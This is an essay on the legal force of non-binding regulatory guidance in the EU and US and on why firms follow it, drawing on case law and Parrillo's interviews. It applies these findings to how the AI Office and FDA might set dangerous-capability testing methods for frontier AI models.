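A firm usually cannot sue to have a non-binding EU document annulled. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice dismissed Belgium's challenge to a recommendation on online gambling because the recommendation was not meant to have binding effects. If even a member state cannot bring such a case, an AI provider has little hope of challenging the Commission's guidelines directly.

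However, a document's legal force depends on its content, not just its label. In 1997 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission communication on pension funds after France argued that it imposed new obligations. The judges looked at the document's content and found that the Commission had gone beyond explaining existing law. The case is the nearest European equivalent to *Appalachian Power*. Guidelines that set a compulsory number of test attempts could be annulled on the same ground.

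There is also an indirect route through the national courts, which the Court of Justice of the European Union widened in *Fédération bancaire française v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), usually called *FBF*. The European Banking Authority (EBA) had issued guidelines on how banks should design and supervise their retail products. According to Agence Europe's *Court interprets scope of European Banking Authority's powers*, the guidelines recommended testing products before and during marketing and correcting any problems. The French banking supervisor decided to apply them to the firms it supervised, and the French Banking Federation went to court.

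The Court of Justice held that the guidelines were not binding, so nobody could bring a direct action against them. A national court could still ask the Court to rule on whether they were valid. The Court found that the EBA had acted within its powers. Bobek (2021), in his opinion as Advocate General (an adviser to the Court), *Fédération bancaire française v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution*, had concluded that the EBA exceeded them.

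*Case C-911/19 Fédération Bancaire Française*, a commentary on the ruling, calls the reasoning ambiguous because the judges first say that the guidelines have no binding effects and then review their legality anyway. It also observes that the Court puts guidelines on the same level as recommendations, although the EU treaty's list of legal acts does not mention guidelines. National courts therefore probably have to take guidelines into consideration too, as *Grimaldi* requires for recommendations. Gentile (2021) concludes that *FBF* and another case from the same year, about a recommendation to the Bulgarian central bank, leave the effects of EU soft law unclear.

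The indirect route also depends on whether a national court will refer the question. The French federation later brought a second case against EBA guidelines. According to Quelhas in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*, France's highest administrative court did not refer that case to the EU Court of Justice.

Two recent data protection rulings show how much depends on whether a document is formally binding. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published an opinion on services that make users choose between targeted advertising and a fee. Meta, which offers such a choice, asked the General Court to annul the opinion. MLex's *Meta's appeal against EU privacy watchdogs' 'consent or pay' opinion rejected* (2025) reports that the judges dismissed the case, partly because the opinion had no binding legal effects on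 third parties.

Meta had pointed to words such as "should" and "should not". The General Court read them in the context of the whole opinion, much as Kavanaugh had read the EPA's guidance, and decided that the Board was calling for careful consideration. In *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, Barczentewicz criticises the result because he thinks the Board's guidance, though non-binding in theory, easily becomes the law that authorities apply. Meta appealed in July 2025 (Newman, 2025, *Meta appeals to EU top court against lower court's 'consent or pay'*).

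WhatsApp, which belongs to the same company, had more success challenging a binding decision that the Board had issued to settle a dispute between national authorities in a case about the service. In *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February that WhatsApp could challenge the decision because it was of direct concern to WhatsApp. It sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether WhatsApp was right.

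Providers can challenge AI test details in court more easily when those details are in a binding document. If the Commission set a minimum number of test attempts in a binding implementing act, a provider would have a much stronger case for bringing an early challenge. If the Commission put the same number in guidelines, a provider would normally have to wait for a decision against it, then dispute the guidelines' interpretation of the law when challenging that decision.

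### Two providers under investigation

The Commission's existing guidelines contain too little about testing to give rise to a dispute over test details, so this example uses hypothetical new Commission guidelines. For each dangerous task, they recommend that providers give the model tools and scaffolding, make 300 attempts, and report the highest success rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence, but they allow other methods. The example involves two providers, neither of which has signed the Code of Practice.

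Firm A follows the guidelines exactly. Its model fails all 300 recommended attempts at a task, so A reports a success rate below 1%. Firm B first trains its model further on the task, which is a stronger form of elicitation, but makes only 60 attempts because each is expensive. The model fails them all, and B reports a rate below about 5%. Both firms release their models. An outside evaluator then gives A's model the same further training, and it succeeds in 12 of 60 attempts. The Commission investigates A because its result now looks wrong, and B because it made 60 attempts instead of 300.

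Article 55 does not list following the guidelines as a way to show compliance, so A and B both have to show that their own means are adequate. This is much easier for A, which can point out that the Commission recommended its method, whereas B has to explain its method from the beginning.

If the Commission wants to fine either firm, the burden of proof shifts to the Commission. The AI Act allows fines for intentional or negligent infringements, and under general EU law the authority must prove the infringement and the firm gets the benefit of the doubt. The courts have not yet decided how this fits with a provider's duty to show that its means are adequate. If the evidence on a test is evenly balanced, the Commission could reasonably tell the provider that it had not shown its means were adequate, but still fail to prove the infringement needed for a fine.

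A's best argument rests on *Dansk Rørindustri*. The Commission published a method and said it would base its enforcement on that method, so it would need a good reason to penalise a firm for using it. A can add that following the regulator's recommendation was hardly negligent. If the Commission had accepted the same test from other providers, A could also argue unequal treatment.

The European Commission has a serious reply. It says in its FAQ on the present guidelines that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary, and it would probably say the same in new guidelines. A general document with that reservation supports legitimate expectations less than a specific assurance to one firm would. Article 55 also requires A to identify and mitigate systemic risks, and the guidelines cannot reduce that duty. Much would depend on what A knew. If its own engineers had found before release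 that further training brought out the dangerous ability, A could not defend itself by pointing to a recommended test that had missed it.

The guidelines would therefore protect A more from a fine than from an order to do better. The Commission could ask A to repeat the test with stronger elicitation and to reduce the risk, because the model is dangerous regardless of what A believed. It would have much more difficulty punishing A for the original test, unless A had known the result was misleading.

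B can first argue that the guidelines are not binding. The Commission cannot fine B for making 60 attempts instead of 300, and would have to show that the 60 attempts did not satisfy Article 55. B also has a good argument on the merits. A's model passed the test over 300 attempts without further training, but succeeded in 20% of attempts with further training, which suggests that the method of elicitation can matter more than the number of attempts.

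But B has to prove that its method was adequate for its own model, and A's failure does not prove that. B would need logs of the further training, evidence that the training had worked, and a reason why a success rate that could be as high as 5% was low enough. Its weak point is the small number of attempts, since 300 failed attempts after the same training would have let it report a rate below 1%. The guidelines give the Commission a natural basis for questioning B about this, even though they bind neither side.

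Either firm could challenge an adverse decision in the General Court. The judges would decide for themselves what Article 55 means, whatever the guidelines contain. They are usually more cautious about complex technical assessments. They check that the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion, but they do not redo the authority's work. The Commission's view on how much elicitation is enough might therefore carry more weight in court than its view on what a word in the Act means.

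Under American law, A could not hold an agency to its guidance, not even the FDA, whose staff need a good reason to depart from it. A could still argue that the agency had acted arbitrarily if it changed course without explaining why. B would be in a stronger position than in Europe if the agency had treated 300 attempts as a minimum. It could cite *Appalachian Power* and ask the court to throw out the number itself, arguing that the agency had never put it through notice and comment.

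## Why firms follow guidance, and what they cannot tell from it

American and European courts agree that a firm may disregard guidance, but firms in many industries hardly ever do. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) gives the fullest account of why. Parrillo, a Yale law professor, interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. They had experience in eight areas of US regulation: the environment, food and drugs, workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, health-care programmes and banking. About a quarter were serving officials, nearly half worked in industry, and most of the others came from unions and non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

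Parrillo found that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, though in some fields they face little. Most of the pressure comes from the way Congress set up each field of regulation. Officials seldom create it on purpose, although critics had long accused agencies of deliberately using guidance to coerce firms without going through notice and comment.

Many firms also want guidance. Parrillo guessed in his testimony to Congress, *Shining Light on the Federal Regulatory Process* (2018), that most firms in most industries consider it a good thing most of the time. A lawyer for appliance makers told him that they would be "cast adrift" without it. A firm that wants to know what the regulator thinks and doesn't object to the answer needs no other reason to comply, so the pressure to comply matters when a firm would rather do something else.

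### Four sources of pressure

Firms have particular reason to follow guidance when they need an agency's permission to sell a product. A drug company may spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on studies before it learns whether the FDA accepts them. A former senior FDA official gave two rules for applicants: find out what the agency wants, then "do it and don't argue". When a company asks to use another method, as the FDA's own regulation allows, the agency often says yes but adds that the choice will be "a review issue", according to another former official. The company then learns whether the FDA accepts the method only after paying for the study.

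This pressure is greater when the permission is more valuable, the criteria are vaguer, applying again costs more and the agency is freer to delay. Under the Clean Air Act, a carmaker can't ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a year or two of questions is enough for a competitor to get ahead. A paper mill has to renew its permit every five years, but the old permit stays valid while the agency considers a timely application, so the mill can argue with the EPA in a way that carmakers won't. Pesticide makers are in a similar position to carmakers before the EPA registers a product, and they run whatever studies it recommends. Afterwards, the agency can cancel the registration only through a lengthy proceeding, so they risk less by declining to run a study.

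Firms that deal with the same agency year after year also follow guidance to stay on good terms with it. Banks are the clearest example. Teams of examiners visit them regularly, and the largest banks have examiners on site all year. The rules are so complicated that no bank obeys all of them all the time, so each bank wants its examiners to treat its mistakes as honest ones. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to answer an examiner's question about guidance with "it was only guidance". One bank accepted criticism based on a magazine article that its examiner had written, because it didn't want a fight. An interviewee who had worked in consumer finance thought that a bank would give up a business line worth $10 million or $20 million to avoid antagonising its regulator, but perhaps not one worth $100 million.

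Drug companies similarly fear that a dispute over one product will affect how the FDA treats the next. Several experienced interviewees thought this fear exaggerated, but a company that believes in retaliation will be cautious whether or not it is right. The head of one law firm's FDA practice insisted that applications succeed or fail on their data. The general counsel of GlaxoSmithKline believed that a few officials do retaliate, but he worried more that officials would unconsciously give less benefit of the doubt to a company that had challenged them.

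Pressure also comes from inside the firm. Drug and device companies have regulatory affairs departments that manage relations with the FDA, and a lawyer who had worked for the agency said that their staff see disagreement with the agency as failure. Many industries also employ compliance officers, whose numbers have grown since federal sentencing guidelines began encouraging compliance programmes in 1991. Many of these officers are not lawyers, and they want to know what the firm has to do, whether the answer comes from a regulation or from guidance. In a 2022 review of the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Edward Rubin suggests that these employees urge the firm to follow guidance partly because doing so makes them more important within it. The evidence on this third source of pressure is thinner than on the first two, since firms publish little about how much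 authority their compliance staff have.

The last source is fear of enforcement. A firm considers how likely the agency is to notice a departure, what an investigation would cost even if the firm won, how likely it is to lose, and how severe the penalty would be. These factors vary widely. The US government excludes three to four thousand people and firms a year from its health-care programmes, and exclusion can close a hospital. Large drug companies, by contrast, can often absorb a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars because it is a manageable share of a product's revenue. Bad publicity matters most when the alleged victims are customers or investors. Studies of share prices found losses several times larger than the expected penalties and damages in accounting fraud cases, but about equal to them in environmental cases.

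Dozens of interviewees gave reasons for following guidance, but only four mentioned that judges might defer to the agency's interpretation. For most firms, a court ruling is too remote to affect their first choice of test.

### Where firms take their chances

Parrillo also identified four fields in which guidance had less influence, and in each, most of these pressures were weak or absent. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, doesn't approve anything in advance and has so few inspectors that the average employer can expect a visit about once a century. Its fines are often between $3,000 and $5,000. A consultant who had spent 29 years at the agency said that the average manufacturer or construction company followed its guidance "not at all". A separate safety agency inspects each mine four times a year, and following guidance is routine there.

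Company size also affects how firms respond to OSHA guidance. Companies with fewer than 500 to 1,000 employees rarely have a full-time safety specialist, while the largest ones usually pay attention to guidance. But some of those large companies know more about safety than OSHA does, and their experts find its guidance frustrating.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises two kinds of firm that respond differently to its guidance. It examines about 150 large banks, which generally read the guidance and usually act on it. It also oversees more than 15,000 other businesses, such as payday lenders and debt collectors, which are much less likely to change their practices because of guidance. These businesses don't need federal approval to merge or expand, many never see an examiner, and a former official said that they often hope the agency will never find them. Because the same agency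 oversees both groups, its own attitude can't explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervision, since banks also tend to be larger and to have more compliance staff.

In the other two fields, the agency has to find offenders and prove each case from the beginning. The Federal Trade Commission sued about 25 fraudulent debt-settlement businesses one by one, with limited effect. Many of the schemes stopped only after it made a binding rule that allowed it to win such cases quickly. Under the Clean Water Act, a landowner can ask the government whether a wetland is protected before building on it. Guidance may work almost as well as a regulation for landowners who ask, but it has much less influence on those who build without asking.

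### Why officials rarely make exceptions

This pressure would matter little if a firm with a good alternative could easily get an exception, but officials often refuse. A former senior EPA official described colleagues who might tell a company, "You're right, but there's nothing I can do for you." Officials usually have respectable reasons for refusing. Competitors that followed the guidance object when a rival doesn't have to. The lawyer who had worked for the FDA said that companies complained far more often about reviewers who ignored guidance than about reviewers who followed it too closely. Journalists, campaigners and members of Congress may suspect a favour. One exception also brings requests for more, which take up time and can make the guidance meaningless.

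Judging an alternative also takes work, because officials fear that a firm isn't telling them the whole story about its method. A former FDA lawyer thought the agency's generic drugs office was less flexible than its new drugs office because it had to approve about ten times as many applications, though others who dealt with the two offices disagreed. Appealing to a supervisor helps less than the rules suggest, because supervisors are busy, know less about the technical question, and don't want to embarrass reviewers who are hard to replace. Some staff also treat guidance as binding. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said she and her colleagues were always having to correct them.

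Sometimes officials refuse alternatives to the guidance because they are convinced that the guidance is right. Parrillo considers this the most troubling reason, since an agency that wants to close a question should make a binding rule and let the public comment first. It came up in several interviews but was only one explanation among many. A drafter who wants guidance on AI tests to be flexible therefore can't rely on officials meaning well, because the agency also needs enough experts with enough time to read the alternatives.

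### What the interviews leave open

Interviews can show that a practice exists and how it works, but, as the Jotwell review points out, they can't show how common it is. Rubin is still convinced when several people with decades of experience describe the same thing. That confidence is reasonable about whether the four pressures exist, but less so about their relative strength.

The choice of interviewees could also have affected the findings. Parrillo started from contacts at the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, and asked each person for further names. Of the 135 interviewees, 35 were serving officials and 58 were former officials, together about 69%. Such people can explain an agency from the inside, but they may also be more inclined to see good faith there. The referrals were also unlikely to reach businesses that had never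 read a guidance document. Even for OSHA, several interviewees admitted that nobody knew how many employers followed its guidance.

There is little quantitative research to fill this gap. Haeder and Yackee (2020), in *Policies that Bind?*, report survey results from a study of 41 FDA policies, 20 made through notice and comment and 21 through guidance. They call guidance the policy tool of choice in food and drug regulation and conclude that the subject clearly needs more quantitative work. Their sample allows a comparison between guidance and binding rules from the same agency. But because it covers only the FDA, it can't show whether firms follow guidance less when an agency has no power of approval.

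Bank lending provides a better test of that idea. In March 2013, three US banking regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. The regulators warned that debt above six times a company's annual earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) would raise concerns in most industries. Firms other than banks also made these loans, so economists could compare closely supervised lenders with those under little or no supervision.

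*Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators had clarified it. The regulators published the clarification, a list of frequently asked questions, in November 2014, about 20 months after the guidance. *Prudential Policies and Their Impact on Credit in the United States* (Calem, Correa and Lee, 2020) also found that the share of risky term loans fell at regulated banks after the clarification.

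This pattern fits Parrillo's account well. The banks with the closest relationship to their regulators responded most, and did so once they had a clearer idea of what the regulators wanted. Clearer wording may not be the whole explanation, because a regulator that clarifies its guidance probably also intends to check whether banks follow it. Kim and colleagues also found that lending moved to firms outside the banking system, and that those firms borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund those loans. The guidance reduced risky lending by the banks, but it is less clear that it made the financial system safer.

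### Frontier AI developers under the same pressures

Parrillo didn't study AI companies, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so we can only infer that his four sources of pressure apply to developers of the most capable models. The table compares the pressure these developers probably face from the AI Office and from a safety institute without regulatory powers.

| Source of pressure | AI Office | Institute without powers |
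|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval | Weak: a provider can release a model without permission, though the Commission can act against it later | None |
| Continuing relationship | Strong: the same office supervises every new model | Moderate at most: the developer can stop cooperating |
| Compliance staff | Probably strong on documents and deadlines, less so on test methods | Depends on whether the developer's researchers respect the advice |
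| Fear of enforcement | Potentially strong, but with little record so far | None directly |

The AI Office's main source of pressure on providers is probably its continuing relationship with them. A provider that releases several models a year will deal with the same officials repeatedly, in private dialogues and through information requests. The Office has promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", according to PPC Land, and a provider that seems cooperative will benefit more from this than one that insists on its legal rights. Noncompliance is also fairly easy to detect, because there are few such companies and the whole industry watches their releases. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a provider with €20 billion in annual sales. But the Commission would first have to prove an infringement, and a provider may reasonably doubt that it would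 try to do so over a disputed test method.

Compliance staff are harder to predict. A legal department will probably want to follow any document from the AI Office. But researchers decide on elicitation and sample size, and they may know more about testing their models than the officials do. They could react like the safety experts at large American companies, who take OSHA seriously but are impatient with its guidance.

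AI developers in Europe are probably under more pressure to follow guidance than an American construction company and less than a drug maker. Large banks are the nearest comparison, although bank examiners work on site and bank regulators can block mergers. If the comparison holds, vague guidance from the AI Office would have little effect until the Office explained it. Strict guidance could also push some risky activity towards companies that the Office watches less closely, such as those that modify other developers' models.

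An institute without powers has to rely mainly on its reputation and on other organisations to give its advice force. In February 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published non-binding recommendations for reopening schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Guidance on Regulatory Guidance* (Yackee, 2021) cites media reports that some state and local officials and teachers' unions planned to treat them as binding. Early accounts warned that, as a result, some schools that couldn't meet the recommendations might stay closed. A safety institute's testing advice could similarly gain force if the AI Office, an insurer or a large customer started asking firms to follow it. The institute would then have little control over how strictly others applied its advice.

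### Three things a firm may not know

A firm that takes guidance seriously may still not know whether a recommended test is the minimum, enough on its own, or one of several options. Legally it is usually an option, but in practice the answer depends on the agency. An environmental lawyer at a large company said that following EPA guidance protects a firm from enforcement 98% of the time. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, firms can ask staff for a letter promising not to recommend enforcement against a planned transaction. The letters have little legal force, but the agency appears never to have acted against a firm that relied on one in good faith. Firms learn from an agency's record how far they can rely on its guidance, and the AI Office's record is only a few months old.

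The recommendation may also be a draft. In 2014, Republican senators complained that the FDA was setting substantive policy through draft guidance and argued that this put companies in a difficult position (The Gray Sheet, *Is Draft Guidance More Than Meets The Eye?*, 2014). Companies can object to a draft, but it is also the best available sign of the agency's current thinking. A trade association official told Parrillo that companies seeking FDA approval follow drafts almost without exception. An FDA official said that confusion about drafts was a bigger complaint than rigid use of final guidance.

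Draft guidance doesn't always change how officials make decisions. When the Obama administration published draft guidance on which waters the Clean Water Act protects, the officials deciding individual cases carried on as before because their checklist still reflected the old document. So a firm has to guess whether a draft has already changed what its reviewer does. This matters for AI because the FDA's main document on testing AI-enabled devices and several of NIST's testing documents are still drafts.

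Firms find it hardest to predict how a regulator will judge an alternative to the recommended method. Published guidance describes the recommended method in detail but usually contains much less about what would persuade officials to accept another. Earlier decisions could help, but many are confidential. A former senior FDA official said that when one company gets permission at a meeting to depart from guidance, other companies may never benefit. The permission may not even help the same company when it later deals with different staff.

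The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes circulars that set out one way of complying with a regulation. Airlines may choose another way, but according to an official at the American airlines' trade association, they would have to repeat much of the research the agency has already done, so the published method becomes the usual one almost immediately.

### Why following is usually the cheaper choice

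A calculation with invented figures shows why firms behave like this even when they expect to be in the right. Suppose the recommended test costs 2 million, a firm's own test costs 1 million, and the delay if the regulator rejects the firm's test costs 30 million. Assume for now that the regulator always accepts the recommended test, and let p be the chance that it rejects the firm's own test.

The recommended test then costs 2 million, while the firm's own test has an expected cost of 1 + 30p million, where p is the chance of rejection. Following the guidance is therefore cheaper once p exceeds 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. For a firm that is 90% sure of acceptance, the expected cost of using its own test is 1 + 30 × 0.1 = 4 million. It will follow the guidance, even though its own test costs half as much to run and would very probably pass.

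More generally, the break-even chance is the extra cost of the recommended test divided by the cost of rejection. In the table, the extra cost stays at 1 million and only the cost of rejection changes.

| Cost of rejection | Following is cheaper if the chance of rejection exceeds |
|---|---|
| 3 million | 1 in 3 |
| 30 million | 1 in 30 |
| 300 million | 1 in 300 |

The paper mill that keeps its old permit is near the top of this table, and the carmaker with a new model waiting to ship is near the bottom. A developer under the AI Act doesn't need approval before release, so a rejection would come afterwards, as a demand for more testing or a restriction on the model. That could be very expensive, but it is less certain and would come later, so the developer has more freedom to use its own methods.

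The regulator might also reject the recommended test. If the chance of that is q, and the chance that it rejects the firm's own test is p, the firm compares an expected cost of 2 + 30q for following the guidance with 1 + 30p for using its own test. Following is cheaper when p is more than about 3.3 percentage points above q. If q is 2%, for example, the firm still follows the guidance once p is above about 5.3%. Doubts about whether the recommended test is sufficient make following the guidance less valuable, but they rarely make the firm's own test more attractive, because the firm usually has the same doubts about that test and more.

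A firm that can't estimate p has even more reason to be cautious. If it thinks the chance of rejection is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, the average is 8%, and the expected cost of using its own test is 3.4 million. If the true figure was 1%, the firm would have saved money by using its own method, and the regulator could have changed its decision by making that figure clear.

### When the firm's own test is better

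If the two tests are equally good, the firm in this example wastes 1 million. The public is much worse off if the firm's own test is better. Suppose 100 models have a dangerous ability, and the recommended test would detect it in 60 of them and the developers' own test in 90. If every developer follows the guidance, 40 dangerous models pass instead of 10. Developers leave the 30 additional missed models out of their calculation because other people would bear most of the harm.

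Running both tests would cost a developer 3 million. That is 1 million more than following the guidance alone, but less than the expected cost of 4 million if the developer runs only its own test and faces a 10% chance of rejection. Some developers would run both because they want to know what their models can do or fear being liable for an accident. Others might prefer not to, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability has to deal with it, possibly by delaying the release, and can't later claim that it didn't know.

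The regulator has good reasons to be suspicious, though. An alternative test may be cheaper because it is less thorough, and the developer has an interest in calling it an improvement. If the alternative revealed the dangerous ability in only 30 of the 100 models, accepting it would let 70 pass. Unless the regulator can tell a good alternative from a less thorough one at reasonable cost, insisting on the recommended method may be safer. An official who wrongly accepts an alternative may also be blamed for an accident, while few people will notice if the agency rejects a good test.

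### Why Meta refused the Code

Meta took the less common path in July 2025, when it announced that it would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. PPC Land quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, as saying that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He also warned that it would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them. He cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to pause implementation.

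Refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty described above, which is the subject of Kaplan's first objection. Meta no longer has to work out what the Code's provisions mean, but it can't be sure how officials will judge its own measures. Refusing can still make sense if a company believes that signing would commit it to more than the law requires.

The second objection is stronger in principle. A voluntary document can include measures that the statute doesn't require, and a company that signs may find it hard to argue later that the extra work was optional. But Kaplan doesn't name the measures he means in the statement PPC Land quotes, so it is hard to judge whether they exceed the Act. His economic warning is partly an argument against regulation in general, and Meta has a commercial interest in making it.

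Meta's refusal to sign also fits the calculation. Meta risked little in the short term, because fines were still more than a year away and it didn't need anyone's approval to release a model in the meantime. A drug company with a product awaiting approval could hardly have ignored an FDA recommendation. Most of the relevant AI providers signed despite the weak short-term pressure, which suggests that many valued the clearer route to compliance or a good relationship with the Office.

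### Early meetings and recorded departures

Defenders of guidance can reply that a regulator can remove much of the uncertainty by talking to firms before they test. In the earlier example, suppose a meeting costs the firm 0.1 million and produces a reliable answer on whether the regulator would accept the firm's own test. With a 10% chance of rejection, the firm will use its own test nine times out of ten and the recommended one otherwise. Its expected cost is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2, or 1.2 million, compared with 2 million for following the guidance without asking. The public also benefits if the firm's test is the better one.

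In a survey of life-science firms described in Xconomy's *It's Complicated* (2010), 87% said that meeting the FDA before submitting material had sped up their applications, and 64% said that it had improved them. Only 53% said that the agency consistently encouraged these meetings, and firms did not always use them. The results are the firms' own impressions, and firms that prepare carefully may be more likely both to ask for a meeting and to win approval quickly. Respondents also complained that changes in review staff had led to new requirements during a review, a kind of surprise that an early meeting should prevent.

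A meeting is much less useful if officials won't commit themselves. FDA staff mostly use early discussions to explain the published guidance, according to a former senior official, and a company told its method will be "a review issue" has learned almost nothing. Private advice can also be unfair. In his 2018 testimony, Parrillo mentions a former official at the Securities and Exchange Commission who once spent 30 hours a week answering companies' questions by telephone. Different staff gave different answers, and companies that called had an advantage over those that didn't. The AI Office's dialogues with individual providers carry the same risk.

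Written records could reduce both problems. Parrillo recommends "principled flexibility", in which an agency explains each departure from guidance in writing and then allows the same departure in similar cases. Competitors can see that nobody received a favour, and officials can limit an exception by stating the facts that justified it. The FAA does something similar for new technology. It first negotiates with individual companies through papers that protect their trade secrets, then publishes a general policy for the whole industry once the technology is mature enough.

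This takes staff time, so many agencies refuse exceptions instead. It also weakens a firm's reason to develop an alternative, since competitors can use the method as soon as the regulator accepts it. Trade associations can spread the cost of arguing for an alternative across firms, and they also protect firms that are afraid of annoying a reviewer.

Confidentiality would be especially hard for the AI Office because it supervises so few providers of the most capable models that competitors could often guess whose test a decision described. The Office could still publish the test method and the reasons for its decision without the model's name or results. Publishing rejected alternatives would also help, because a provider that knew why the Office had turned down 60 attempts, for example, could estimate much better whether the Office would accept 150.

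## Whether guidance keeps up with changing tests

Firms accept uncertainty about guidance in return for flexibility, so it matters whether the flexibility is real. The argument for it depends on four premises: AI tests go out of date quickly, legislators and agencies can't amend statutes and binding rules fast enough to keep up, an authority can revise guidance fast enough, and it will actually do so. The evidence for the last premise is the weakest.

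### How quickly tests go out of date

In April 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%. If a regulator had planned to use the experts' average as a warning level, a model would have passed it before the test was published.

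ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, stayed hard for AI models a little longer. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released it in March 2025, the best models scored in single digits, compared with about 60% for the average person. In February 2026, less than eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

Two well-known tests are too few to show how long a typical test stays useful, and studies of how much a model helps a person may stay useful for longer than puzzles or written exams. Some test details rarely need updating. The formula for a margin of error will be the same in ten years, and an inspector will still want to see the model version and the full logs. The need for fast updates is therefore a reason to put benchmarks, thresholds and elicitation methods in guidance, but not a reason to put record-keeping there.

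The harm from an outdated test depends on how the regulator uses it. Suppose developers may skip an expensive laboratory study if their model scores below the average virologist on a written exam. Once every new model beats the average virologist, every developer has to pay for the study, which wastes money if some of the models are harmless but doesn't let a dangerous one through. Outdated instructions for drawing out a model's abilities during testing can let a dangerous model through. If the guidance still recommends a single prompt and no tools when users routinely give models tools and many attempts, developers will report low scores for models that can do much more.

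### How long a statute or a binding rule takes

The EU took more than three years to make the AI Act, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the Act's entry into force in August 2024. It amended the Act in just over eight months, from the Commission's proposal of the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 to the date the changes took effect, 27 July 2026.

That is quick enough to weaken the claim that statutes can't keep up. But the legislators had a deadline, because most of the Act was about to apply, and their main change was to move dates. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a critique by a legal scholar, argues that the EU only gave itself more time and left the Act's real problems unsolved. Legislators would find it harder to agree on a new elicitation method than on a later date.

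Legislators who reopen a statute tend to make other changes too. According to Mayer Brown, the Omnibus includes a ban on apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent, new rules on using personal data to correct bias, and a different regime for machinery. Amending the Act every year to update the tests would probably reopen other disputes.

Binding rules from an agency can take much longer than the Omnibus did. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues studied the FDA's most important rules from 2000 to 2012 and found that the median time to finish one was 7.3 years, including the work before the formal proposal (reported in Medical Xpress, 2014). A smaller rule, such as one that changed only the number of test attempts, might be quicker, but it would still have to go through notice and comment.

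There is little record so far of delegated acts under the AI Act, but the Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 August 2028, just over two years, to adopt delegated acts that bring the AI duties into machinery law. The Parliament and the Council then have three to six months to object, so the acts could take effect as late as February 2029. A simple change, such as a new compute threshold, might need much less preparation, but the time for objections would be the same.

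### What the FDA managed during the pandemic

An authority can produce guidance quickly if it has to. The FDA issued 84 new guidance documents on COVID-19 between 2020 and 2022, according to its December 2023 *Draft Report and Plan on Best Practices for Guidance*. It published them for immediate use and took comments afterwards.

One of these documents covered tests for the virus. The FDA's device centre published templates alongside it, showing what data developers should submit, and updated the templates as it learned more. Officials could do the same for AI tests, with a stable document on principles and templates that they replace when better methods appear.

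The FDA's speed during the pandemic also depended on unusual conditions. The agency put COVID-19 ahead of other work and devoted what it calls unprecedented resources to it. Other parts of the government reviewed its documents faster than usual. For about 21 of the 84 documents, the FDA relied on a waiver of the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires the White House budget office to approve most new government requests for information. That approval usually takes six to nine months. A US agency that asked AI developers to report their results in a standard form would probably need it too, and much of a test's useful life could pass while the agency waited.

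The FDA has found a faster way to issue some ordinary guidance. In 2017 its drug centre began a trial with short documents on particular diseases. They were under ten pages and mostly in bullet points, and several offices reviewed them at the same time instead of one after another. The centre's new-drugs office published more than 100 guidance documents in 2018 and 2019, an increase of over 200%, and half of them used this process. The agency considers the format generally unsuitable for complex issues. A first document on AI testing would be too complex for it, but an update that replaced one benchmark with another might not be.

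### How long drafts stay drafts

In its *Report and Plan on Best Practices for Guidance* (2024), which Congress ordered, the FDA writes that it intends guidance to be faster to develop than regulations and "ideally, more quickly revised". But BioCentury's *FDA reports delays in finalizing draft guidances* (2015) gives figures the agency sent to the Senate on how long guidance took to finalise. For documents finalised between mid-2009 and mid-2014, the average time from draft to final version was 710 days at the drug centre, 743 at the biologics centre and 797 at the device centre. The FDA also listed 171 drafts from before 2014 that it still hadn't finished. One document took 15 years, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA defends guidance timekeeping but admits one document took 15 years* (2015).

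The delays seem to have grown since. Epstein Becker Green (2024), a law firm's analysis of the FDA's database, found that the average time to finalise a document rose from under 20 months to over 60 across a dozen years. Its author, an industry lawyer, declares as an interest that his 1995 petition led the FDA to adopt good guidance practices.

The rise may exaggerate how much the FDA has slowed down, because finalising old drafts raises the average. Suppose it finalises ten one-year-old drafts in one year, and the next year finalises ten more plus five that are ten years old. The average rises from one year to four, even though new drafts move as quickly as before. The FDA also publishes more than it used to, announcing an average of 101 guidance documents a year from 2005 to 2010 and 173 a year from 2011 to 2019.

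But the FDA does have a backlog of draft guidance. Conti (2025), in *The scope and contents of CDER's draft guidance portfolio*, counted 233 drafts from the agency's drug centre in January 2025. Of these, 35 were more than ten years old, and the oldest dated from 1998. The agency once withdrew 47 drafts it had never finalized, some of them from 1991, because they had become outdated (Mondaq's *FDA withdraws collection of draft guidances that were never finalized*).

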